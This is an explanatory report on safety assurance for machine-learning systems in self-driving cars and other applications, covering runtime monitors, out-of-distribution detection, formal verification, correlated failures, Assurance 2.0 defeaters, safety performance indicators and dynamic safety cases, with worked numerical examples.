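Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, first estimate how rare failures must be. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars would be a disaster in Germany, where about 3,200 people die on the roads each year. They infer that the public may want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At 30 mph, 100 times safer means at most about three fatal accidents per billion hours, and 1,000 times safer means a tenth of that.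 These rates are close to the target for aircraft.

Testing alone can't support such a claim, because it would take far too many failure-free hours, as an earlier section explained. Bloomfield and Rushby add that valid testing is difficult even for a target of one failure in 1,000 uses, because testers must choose cases at random in the proportions that occur in real use, reproduce the real surroundings and judge every result correctly.

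Aircraft makers fill the gap by examining how the system works until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults. If they are 95 per cent sure that it contains none, 10,000 failure-free hours can support confidence in the next 100,000. Ten copies tested in parallel would complete those 10,000 hours in six weeks.

Engineers can't examine a neural network this way, so Bloomfield and Rushby want to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can understand.

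The clearest example of a monitor with a backup system is a drone that has to stay inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. Neither safeguard uses machine learning, so engineers can assure that the drone will stay inside the block however badly its learned software behaves.

A car's safeguard has to locate pedestrians, which is hard without machine learning. Simple emergency braking protects against only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the American Automobile Association found existing systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side-on collisions at junctions. Emergency braking also wouldn't stop a robotaxi from blocking a fire engine.

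They therefore propose several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe bounds, and a strongly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The table shows what different layers would do in a car.

| Arrangement | Result if the main channel misses a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Main channel alone | Nothing corrects the error. |
| Checker that uses the main channel's list of objects | The checker approves the plan, because the pedestrian isn't on the list. |
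| Checker with its own learned perception | The checker may detect the pedestrian, but nobody can strongly assure that it will. |
| The same checker, plus simple emergency braking | The car also brakes if the simple system can detect this kind of danger. |

The middle layer makes the crude backup more tolerable. In the cardboard-box example, a learned checker could detect the obstruction early and change lanes, so the emergency brakes would seldom be needed. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest simple backups for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways. Another component would then have to identify the current conditions, and it would need strong assurance too.

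The approach is most convincing when the simple backup covers every serious hazard, as it nearly does for the drone. Even if a robotaxi's emergency braking worked perfectly, preventing many kinds of crash would still depend on the learned layers.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Some monitors try to judge whether the network is likely to be reliable in its current surroundings, instead of checking each plan. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for European cars to illustrate the problem.

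| Sign in front of the car | Why the detector may fail | Monitor that might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign | The sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). | One that compares location, weather and other conditions with the written limits |
| A European sign with very few training images | The image is unfamiliar. | One that compares new images with the training data |
| A sign that the network failed to learn despite enough images | The network is wrong about a familiar image. | One that looks for signs of error in the network's internal activity or output |

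*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies the same distinctions to a system that finds the runway during landing. The paper warns that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error, because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and get some familiar ones wrong.

A simple way to detect unfamiliar images is to measure their distance from the training images. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 120, with a standard deviation of 20. A night image with a brightness of 40 is four standard deviations away, so a monitor with a threshold of three would flag it. With many features, engineers can use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account that some features vary together:

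*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the new image's list of features, *μ* is the average list in the training data, and *Σ* describes how the features vary, both individually and together.

The network might handle the flagged night image correctly. A lane detector might also mistake a tar-sealed crack for a lane marking in an image with a brightness of 125, which this monitor would not flag. Hodge and colleagues list dangerous images that closely resemble the training data as an open problem.

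In one reviewed study, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, detected images from unfamiliar categories that resembled familiar ones with over 90 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar categories, and a developer can't name every unfamiliar category in advance. Another study compared several scoring methods and found that none was best across all datasets and models.

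Hodge and colleagues also object to treating high accuracy as proof of safety. A monitor that made ten decisions a second and got 99 per cent of them right would still make 360 mistakes an hour.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine several warning signs for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace the conditions that could cause it. They turn these conditions into a Bayesian network, which calculates how each one changes the probability of the others. As the car drives, the network combines weather, light, speed and the detector's own uncertainty into a confidence score.

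Suppose the detector finds 99.9 per cent of obstacles in dry weather and 98 per cent in rain. If the car's sensors indicate a 90 per cent chance of rain, the expected detection rate is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 99.9, or 98.2 per cent. The car could slow down when this figure falls too low.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the calculation in a driving simulator with changing weather. They reported no rates of missed dangers or false alarms, so the demonstration shows only that a car can compute such a score. They also used simulated drives to learn operating limits, but some of the resulting rules conflict. For example, a car at 60 km/h in light rain can satisfy both a rule that puts it inside the limits and one that puts it outside.

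Monte Carlo dropout estimates the detector's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers vary. Hodge and colleagues consider this insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

### Missed dangers and needless stops

Salako and Muhammad use an invented log to show why making a monitor's threshold stricter isn't enough. In six successive decisions, a car is between 2.9 and 3.3 seconds from a collision at its current closing speed. The monitor intervenes once needlessly and misses one danger. No threshold on the time to collision would get all six decisions right, because some safe moments have shorter times than some dangerous ones.

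*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for this trade-off. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor's interventions. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor.

Suppose the main channel would cause 100 crashes over a given distance without a monitor. The monitor prevents a crash whenever it detects a danger, but one in 20 of its needless stops causes a rear-end crash.

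| Setting | Dangers missed | Needless stops | Crashes from those stops | Total crashes left | Crashes avoided overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 1,000 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Moderate | 20 | 100 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Lenient | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 |

The strict setting misses the fewest dangers but results in the most crashes. A developer who reported only the share of dangers caught would choose it. The choice could change if the developer also considered severity, since hitting a pedestrian usually does more harm than a low-speed rear-end crash.

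Guerin and colleagues stress that a monitor's scores apply only to the model and operating domain that were tested. Retraining the pedestrian detector or moving the car to another city could change every row of the table.

### What a proof about a network establishes

A formal proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested. A tiny network shows how this works. It receives the brightness of two patches of an image, *x*₁ and *x*₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates:

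*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*s* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ − 0.4

The network reports a pedestrian if *s* is above zero. For the image (0.6, 0.4), *s* is 0.4, so it reports one. An engineer can prove that changing either patch by up to 0.1 never alters the answer:

1. After any such change, *x*₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The smallest possible value of 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is 1.0 − 0.5, so *h*₁ is at least 0.5.
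3. The largest possible value of *x*₂ − *x*₁ is 0.5 − 0.5, so *h*₂ is always zero.
4. Therefore *s* is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the network always reports a pedestrian.

The property no longer holds if the changes can be as large as 0.2. The image (0.4, 0.6) gives *s* = −0.6, so the network detects no pedestrian.

Real networks are far harder to analyse. In their 2020 report, Bloomfield and colleagues described an early method tested on a network with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. A later method handled hundreds, but it assumed that only some neurons mattered for each input. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that methods for guaranteeing robustness had still not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector.

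A more basic problem, which larger proofs wouldn't solve, is that the proof doesn't establish that the network's original answer was right. If the image (0.6, 0.4) actually showed a lamp post, every step above would still hold, and the proof would show that the network was consistently wrong. For this reason and those in the first section, Bloomfield and colleagues could find no claim about a vehicle's safety that this kind of proof would support.

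Proofs are more useful when engineers can specify the right answer. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of Reluplex, a 2017 tool that its developers applied to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes sensor measurements and advises the aircraft how to turn. A conventional lookup table already specified the advice, so engineers could write requirements for a network that did the same job and check them mathematically. They can't write requirements for a pedestrian detector in the same way, because no table lists every possible image of a pedestrian.

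Later work also proves narrower properties. Bloomfield and Rushby mention proofs about lane detection, though they note that conventional software can detect lanes too. Hodge and colleagues describe methods that check a planned path while the vehicle is moving. These calculate where the vehicle and other road users could be over the next few seconds, and one hands control to a safety controller if it finds a possible danger.

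Such proofs would suit a checker well because they deal with movement, which engineers can describe in equations. But they depend on the list of objects, so if a pedestrian is missing from the list, the car can hit the pedestrian even if the proof is mathematically correct.

### When the main system and checker fail together

The case for a separate checker often relies on multiplying failure rates. If the main channel and the checker each fail in one encounter in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this reasoning simplistic because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so both channels may fail together. They doubt, for example, that any test set included a pedestrian thrown under the car's wheels, as happened in the Cruise crash.

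The correct calculation is

P(both fail) = P(main channel fails) × P(checker fails, given that the main channel fails)

If two systems each fail with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the probability that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The table uses *p* = 1/10,000.

| Correlation | Chance that both fail | Improvement over one system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
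| 0.001 | 11 in 100 million | About 900 times |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 1 million | About 100 times |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | None |

A correlation of 0.01 would be negligible in most fields, but here it removes 99 per cent of the expected improvement.

A single difficult condition can produce this much correlation. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens with a low sun ahead, and each system then fails 5 per cent of the time. In all other encounters, each fails five times in 100,000. Each system's overall failure rate is still about one in 10,000. Even if the two fail independently within each condition, both fail in about 2.5 encounters per million, nearly all of them in low sun. That is 250 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two overall failure rates.

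Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the checker different sensors, training data or software. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes one monitor that compares the outputs of several different perception programs by vote, and a second that flags unfamiliar objects. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that such combinations are generally more reliable than their individual members, but say the benefit in a particular case is hard to estimate. Voting doesn't help if all the programs were trained on images that omit the same danger.

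Full independence is as hard to demonstrate as extreme reliability. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one joint failure in 100 million encounters would require 300 million encounters with no joint failure. If a pedestrian steps out once every 1,000 miles, as in an earlier example, that is 300 billion miles of driving.

Engineers could test a more modest claim by collecting 300 independent, representative failures of the main channel, mostly from simulation, and running the checker on each one. If it caught them all, the rule of three would support the claim that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such failures. If the main channel fails once in 10,000 encounters, the pair would then fail in fewer than one encounter in a million. This calculation does not assume that the two systems fail independently, but the simulator would have to reproduce the conditions that make both fail,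 including low sun.

The engineers would also have to repeat the exercise after retraining the main channel, because retraining can change how much a monitor helps, as the simulator study by Terrosi and colleagues showed.

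## Safety arguments that are revised during operation

Some proposals have engineers keep checking the safety case, before launch and for as long as the vehicle is in use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* describes a widespread habit among car makers of writing the safety argument only after design and testing are finished. Engineers who work this way tend to build the argument around the evidence they already have, so they may leave out claims that nobody tested.

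### Recording doubts as defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing safety cases that makes the search for defeaters part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto that introduced it, reports that safety cases had served traditional systems well but were "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. The method keeps the usual claims, arguments and evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how engineers add defeaters to them:

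1. Anyone who suspects a flaw attaches a doubt to the claim, argument or evidence in question. The doubt can be as vague as a feeling that something is missing.
2. Software marks that part of the case as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim.
3. Engineers investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or sharpen it into a specific defeater with its own argument and evidence.
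4. If the defeater proves wrong, they record the reason for later reviewers.
5. If it proves right, they change the safety case and perhaps the vehicle, or openly accept the flaw as a risk small enough to tolerate.

Take the claim "On freeways, the vehicle recognises a lane that cones have closed and stays out of it", which Waymo's cars violated repeatedly in 2026. An imaginary developer might record these defeaters:

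| Defeater | What the engineers find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The test images include few closures at night. | The detector misses more cones at night. | They collect night images, retrain the detector and test it again. |
| The map may not show a closure that began an hour ago. | The vehicle finds closures with its cameras and doesn't need the map. | They refute the defeater and keep the test results. |
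| The vehicle may see the cones but drive between them to avoid another hazard. | It does this in simulation. | They change the planning software. |
| A lorry may have knocked over some of the cones. | The vehicle drives through about half of the resulting gaps. | They accept the risk if such gaps are rare enough. |

The third defeater matches one of the explanations in Waymo's recall filing. The claim covers both recognising the closure and staying out of it, so a developer who tested only the cone detector would have evidence only for the recognition part.

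The fourth requires a calculation. Suppose the developer tolerates one incursion per 1,000 closures. If one closure in 2,000 has a gap and the vehicle enters half of the gaps, this flaw alone causes one incursion per 4,000 closures, a quarter of the allowance. Four accepted flaws of that size would use all of it. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore have assessors consider both the number and size of the risks a developer has accepted, and eliminate all but the negligible ones.

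They also want assessors to check how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure they list is

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

where *E* is the evidence and *C* is the claim. Suppose the vehicle enters either one closure in 1,000, as the developer claims, or one in 100. It has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 different closures correctly in the first case and a 37 per cent chance in the second. The ratio is about 2.5, which is weak support for the claim. Passing 1,000 different closures correctly gives a ratio of about 8,500. But if 1,000 cars pass the same closure and all respond in the same way, the ratio is only 1.01, because even the worse vehicle would handle that one closure correctly 99 per cent of the time. The measure then comes out close to zero, however long the log of successful passes.

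### Tying measurements to claims

Engineers can find some defeaters only after launch. They can look for these with safety performance indicators, which the Open Autonomy template also uses. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. A camera's 1 per cent miss rate isn't an indicator on its own, because the vehicle has other sensors and someone has to decide how many misses the vehicle can tolerate. A measurement of how smoothly the vehicle corners is an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

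UL 4600 requires developers to have both indicators that give early warning and indicators that count harm, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024).

An early indicator for road works could measure how far ahead the car recognises a closure. A car needs about 89 metres to stop from 65 mph under the braking assumptions used earlier. The developer might claim that its cars recognise at least 99 per cent of freeway closures 150 metres or more before the first cone. At 150 metres, the car would have a margin of 61 metres.

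- **Measurement:** the number of late recognitions in the last 200 closures.
- **Threshold:** six or more.
- **Response:** the fleet stays off freeways at night, when crews close most lanes, until engineers have found the cause.

If the cars recognise 1 per cent of closures late, a batch of 200 closures has only a 1.6 per cent chance of six or more late recognitions, so false alarms are rare. If a new release raises the rate to 5 per cent, the chance is 94 per cent. Engineers who see a breach also know to examine the recognition claim rather than the brakes or the planning software, and the breach can occur before any car has entered a closed lane.

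The warning may still come slowly. In an earlier example, a fleet met about 143 closures in 40 days. At that rate, a fleet that recognises 5 per cent of closures late would take almost five weeks, on average, to reach its sixth late recognition. By then, a company that updates its software every six weeks would be about to replace the faulty release.

A single incident often can't show whether a safety case is wrong. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. When one happens, it may be the one the developer allowed for or the start of a trend, and only data from the whole fleet can show which. The response should also match the danger. Ratiu and colleagues list options that range from driving more slowly, to reducing the operating area, to grounding the fleet.

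A car cannot log a closure it fails to recognise. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone. The paper's indicator counts a violation when the detector misses more than a set share of the nearby cones in a video frame. On a real freeway, the developer would need to learn of missed closures from another source, such as road agencies' closure schedules or staff who review the footage.

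Herd and colleagues also calculate how the indicator should change confidence in the claim. If the evidence includes *r* successes and *s* failures, they divide confidence into three parts that add up to 1:

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Herd and colleagues' detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones before deployment, which gives a belief of 95.6 per cent, a disbelief of 4.3 per cent and an uncertainty of 0.1 per cent. If it had found ten cones out of ten, the belief would be only 83 per cent and the uncertainty 17 per cent. This calculation of uncertainty accounts only for the number of cones, so they add more uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

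Adding new results to these counts would change the figure only slowly. If the detector then missed ten cones in a row, its overall success rate would fall only from 95.7 to 95.3 per cent, even though ten consecutive misses could mean that the car was already inside the work zone. Herd and colleagues therefore use a rule that raises confidence gradually while there are no violations and cuts it immediately after one. The figure then works better as a warning, but it no longer follows from Bayes' theorem, so an assessor can't use it as the prior confidence in the formulas for failure-free driving.

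### Expanding on the strength of the safety case

In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, Koopman proposed the safety case as a potentially better basis than crash-free miles for each expansion of a fleet.

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a 2024 seminar discussed one way to combine a safety case with a driving record. The claims in a strong safety case would supply the prior confidence, and monitoring the deployed vehicles would update it. The developer could count only crashes and other failures of the whole vehicle, or could also update individual claims about the vehicle's components and the assumptions behind those claims.

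Zoox adds up the predicted risks from hardware, software and operation, compares the total with human crash data for similar roads, and checks its predictions against its fleet's record, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). The company said that 3 million miles of driving had given it "quite a high confidence" in the prediction.

How far that confidence is justified depends on the claim.

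| Claim | What 3 million miles would contain | Use of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | About 11 injury crashes at Waymo's human benchmark | A fair check |
| The detector responds late to fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 | About 3,000 encounters, if a pedestrian steps out every 1,000 miles | Just enough, if it is never late |
| The detector responds late to fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 | The same 3,000 encounters | Too few |
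| Fewer deaths than human drivers | About 0.03 deaths at the national human rate | Almost none |

Monitoring individual claims therefore provides much more information from the same miles, but the prediction about deaths still depends almost entirely on the company's analysis.

A safety case also makes it harder to explain away a crash. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that a manufacturer might call a crash extremely rare, blame someone else or say the next software version has fixed the problem. A developer who relies on crash-free miles could use any of these excuses to leave the crash out of the count. In a safety case, each excuse is a new claim that needs evidence, and a reviewer can attach a defeater to it.

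The proposal has a serious gap, however, because the Bayesian methods need a number for prior confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe the available ways of calculating one from a safety case as "fairly weak". Suppose the top claim depends on ten lower claims and engineers are 99 per cent sure of each. Unless they know how the doubts are related, they can guarantee only 90 per cent confidence in the top claim, and with 100 lower claims they can guarantee none. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors instead ask whether any credible new information would change their judgement. That is a sensible question for a reviewer, but a regulator can't tell from the answer whether to allow 200 cars or 2,000.

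Regulators can partly avoid this problem by setting some of the measurements themselves. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, has proposed five permit stages with limits on fleet size, area, hours and weather. To advance, an operator would have to meet standards for collisions, obstruction of emergency crews, unplanned stops and vehicles that staff have to retrieve. Several of these events are common enough to measure in a small fleet. Because the regulator would set the standards, a company couldn't relax one that its cars had failed to meet.

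### What should trigger a revision

A conventional safety case describes the system at launch and can soon be out of date. Engineers or software update a dynamic safety case during operation as monitoring data arrive. In *A Vision for the Dynamic Safety Assurance of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge propose a version in which software would revise parts of the argument automatically. If the calculated level of assurance fell below a regulator's threshold, the car might pull over or gather more information with its sensors. The paper is a research plan and has no results.

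In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, first released in November 2025, engineers adapt a general safety argument template to their vehicle and its target operational domain, then keep revising it after launch. The paper's example is a self-driving lorry that travels between depots on motorways but must not operate in heavy snow. One indicator measures how often the lorry fails to detect heavy snow, and another measures how often it reaches a safe state after starting an emergency manoeuvre.

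| Trigger | Possible revision |
|---|---|
| An indicator crosses its threshold, but the cause is a wrong assumption about what was normal. | Correct the assumption and perhaps the threshold |
| The lorry fails to detect heavy snow too often. | Restrict where it operates or change its sensors, then rewrite that part of the argument |
| The lorry often fails to reach a safe state. | Improve the manoeuvre and collect new evidence |
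| A new law, standard or safety mechanism appears. | Check the claims it affects |
| The template lacks a necessary claim. | Add the claim here and correct the template for later projects |

The last trigger arises in the example itself. The template includes claims that the lorry can detect when it has left its operating conditions, but none that it then carries out the emergency manoeuvre. A developer could therefore support every claim in the template even if the lorry detected snow and kept driving.

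The trigger in the first row is open to abuse. Thresholds set before launch are partly guesswork, so some early breaches will be false alarms. But raising the threshold is the easiest way for a company to end an embarrassing breach. An assessor should therefore be able to see every change to a threshold, the reason for it and whether someone outside the release team approved it.

### Approving changes in advance

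In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan, such as updates to a learned component, without a new submission each time, provided it follows the plan. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still needs the usual review.

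For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a program that detects tumours on scans from new machines. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a set of scans that weren't used to train it, and to do no worse than the old version for any group of patients. The FDA would agree to that test before anyone knew the result, so the manufacturer couldn't choose an easier one afterwards.

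A car regulator could apply the same idea to a cone detector, but the test would be harder to design. Stored scans with confirmed diagnoses allow a fairly direct check of a tumour detector, but a car with a better cone detector may still drive between the cones. The simulator study by Terrosi and colleagues showed that a network can improve while the whole vehicle becomes more dangerous. The plan would therefore have to include tests of the complete vehicle and a rule for withdrawing an update that passed those tests and then failed on the road, as happened with the software Waymo introduced in June 2026.

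### Extending the argument to general-purpose AI

The same methods are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know how people will use it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining arguments about the model with arguments about the setting where people use it. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The table applies the parts of the BIG argument to a hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise referral letters.

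| Part of the argument | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Does faster treatment justify the risks to privacy, and do some patients get worse summaries than others? |
| The whole system | Will a doctor notice if a summary leaves out an allergy? |
| A model trained for one purpose | If a second model ranks the letters by urgency, did its training data resemble these patients? |
| The general-purpose model | What dangerous abilities does the model have, and do its safeguards work? |

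Habli and colleagues built the middle two parts on SACE and AMLAS, the methods described earlier for autonomous systems and their learned components. Most published work on safety cases for the largest AI models concerns the last part, especially whether criminals could misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model could pass every test for such misuse and still omit the allergy. The hospital would also have to revisit its argument whenever the supplier updated the model, since an update could change the summaries even if the hospital changed nothing.

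Defeaters work much the same way in a safety case for a frontier AI model as in one for a car. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day. If a reviewer doubts the evidence, the developer has to answer the doubt, reduce the risk or accept the risk that remains. The paper points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how strong the evidence has to be. They can compare a road vehicle with human drivers, but they have no similar benchmark for a model that thousands of companies use in different ways.

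### Bias, upkeep and missing evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to deliberately raise doubts, called defeaters, to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Their report doesn't cover how to search for defeaters systematically, and their software treats each step of the argument as sound unless someone has challenged it. A step that nobody examined can therefore look the same as one that a hostile expert examined and accepted. A team that wants to launch on time could also record and refute 50 easy defeaters but miss a serious one.

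Planting known flaws in the safety case could test the reviewers. If they found eight of ten planted flaws and 20 real ones, a rough estimate would be 25 real flaws in total, five of them still undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if the planted flaws were easier to find than the real ones, but it would be more informative than a count of refuted defeaters.

Keeping a safety case up to date can take a lot of work. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims, the system is retrained for a release every six weeks, and each retraining affects 200 claims. If an engineer needs two hours to recheck each affected claim, every release requires 400 hours of work, or ten weeks for one person. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe traditional safety case evaluation as slow and highly manual, and hope that automation will help. But companies and industries structure their safety cases differently, which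 makes common tools hard to build. Software can list the claims that depend on a retrained detector, but someone still has to judge whether the old evidence supports them.

Even a well-kept case can have weak indicators. Ratiu and colleagues list 11 ways indicators could fail. For example, a claim may be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, or a breach may come too late for anyone to prevent harm. Large safety cases also have too many claims to measure them all. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that check the other indicators. The most useful one detects harm that occurred without an earlier breach lower in the argument. If a car entered a closed lane while every measurement of its cone detector and planning software was normal, the developer would know that it was measuring the wrong things.

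The largest gap in the evidence is whether safety cases prevent accidents. British nuclear regulators adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after disasters of their own. According to Habli and colleagues, organisations have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, and critics point to a lack of robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. Safety cases can also become a paper exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan found.

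Whether keeping a safety case up to date reduces accidents would be hard to measure. Serious accidents are rare, and a company that maintains its safety case carefully probably takes more care in other ways too, so a lower accident rate wouldn't show that the safety case was responsible. Studying the history of the indicators would be more practical. If developers published every breach of an indicator's limit, with its date and their response, researchers could count how many serious incidents followed a warning, how many came without one, and how often a company kept operating its vehicles after a warning.
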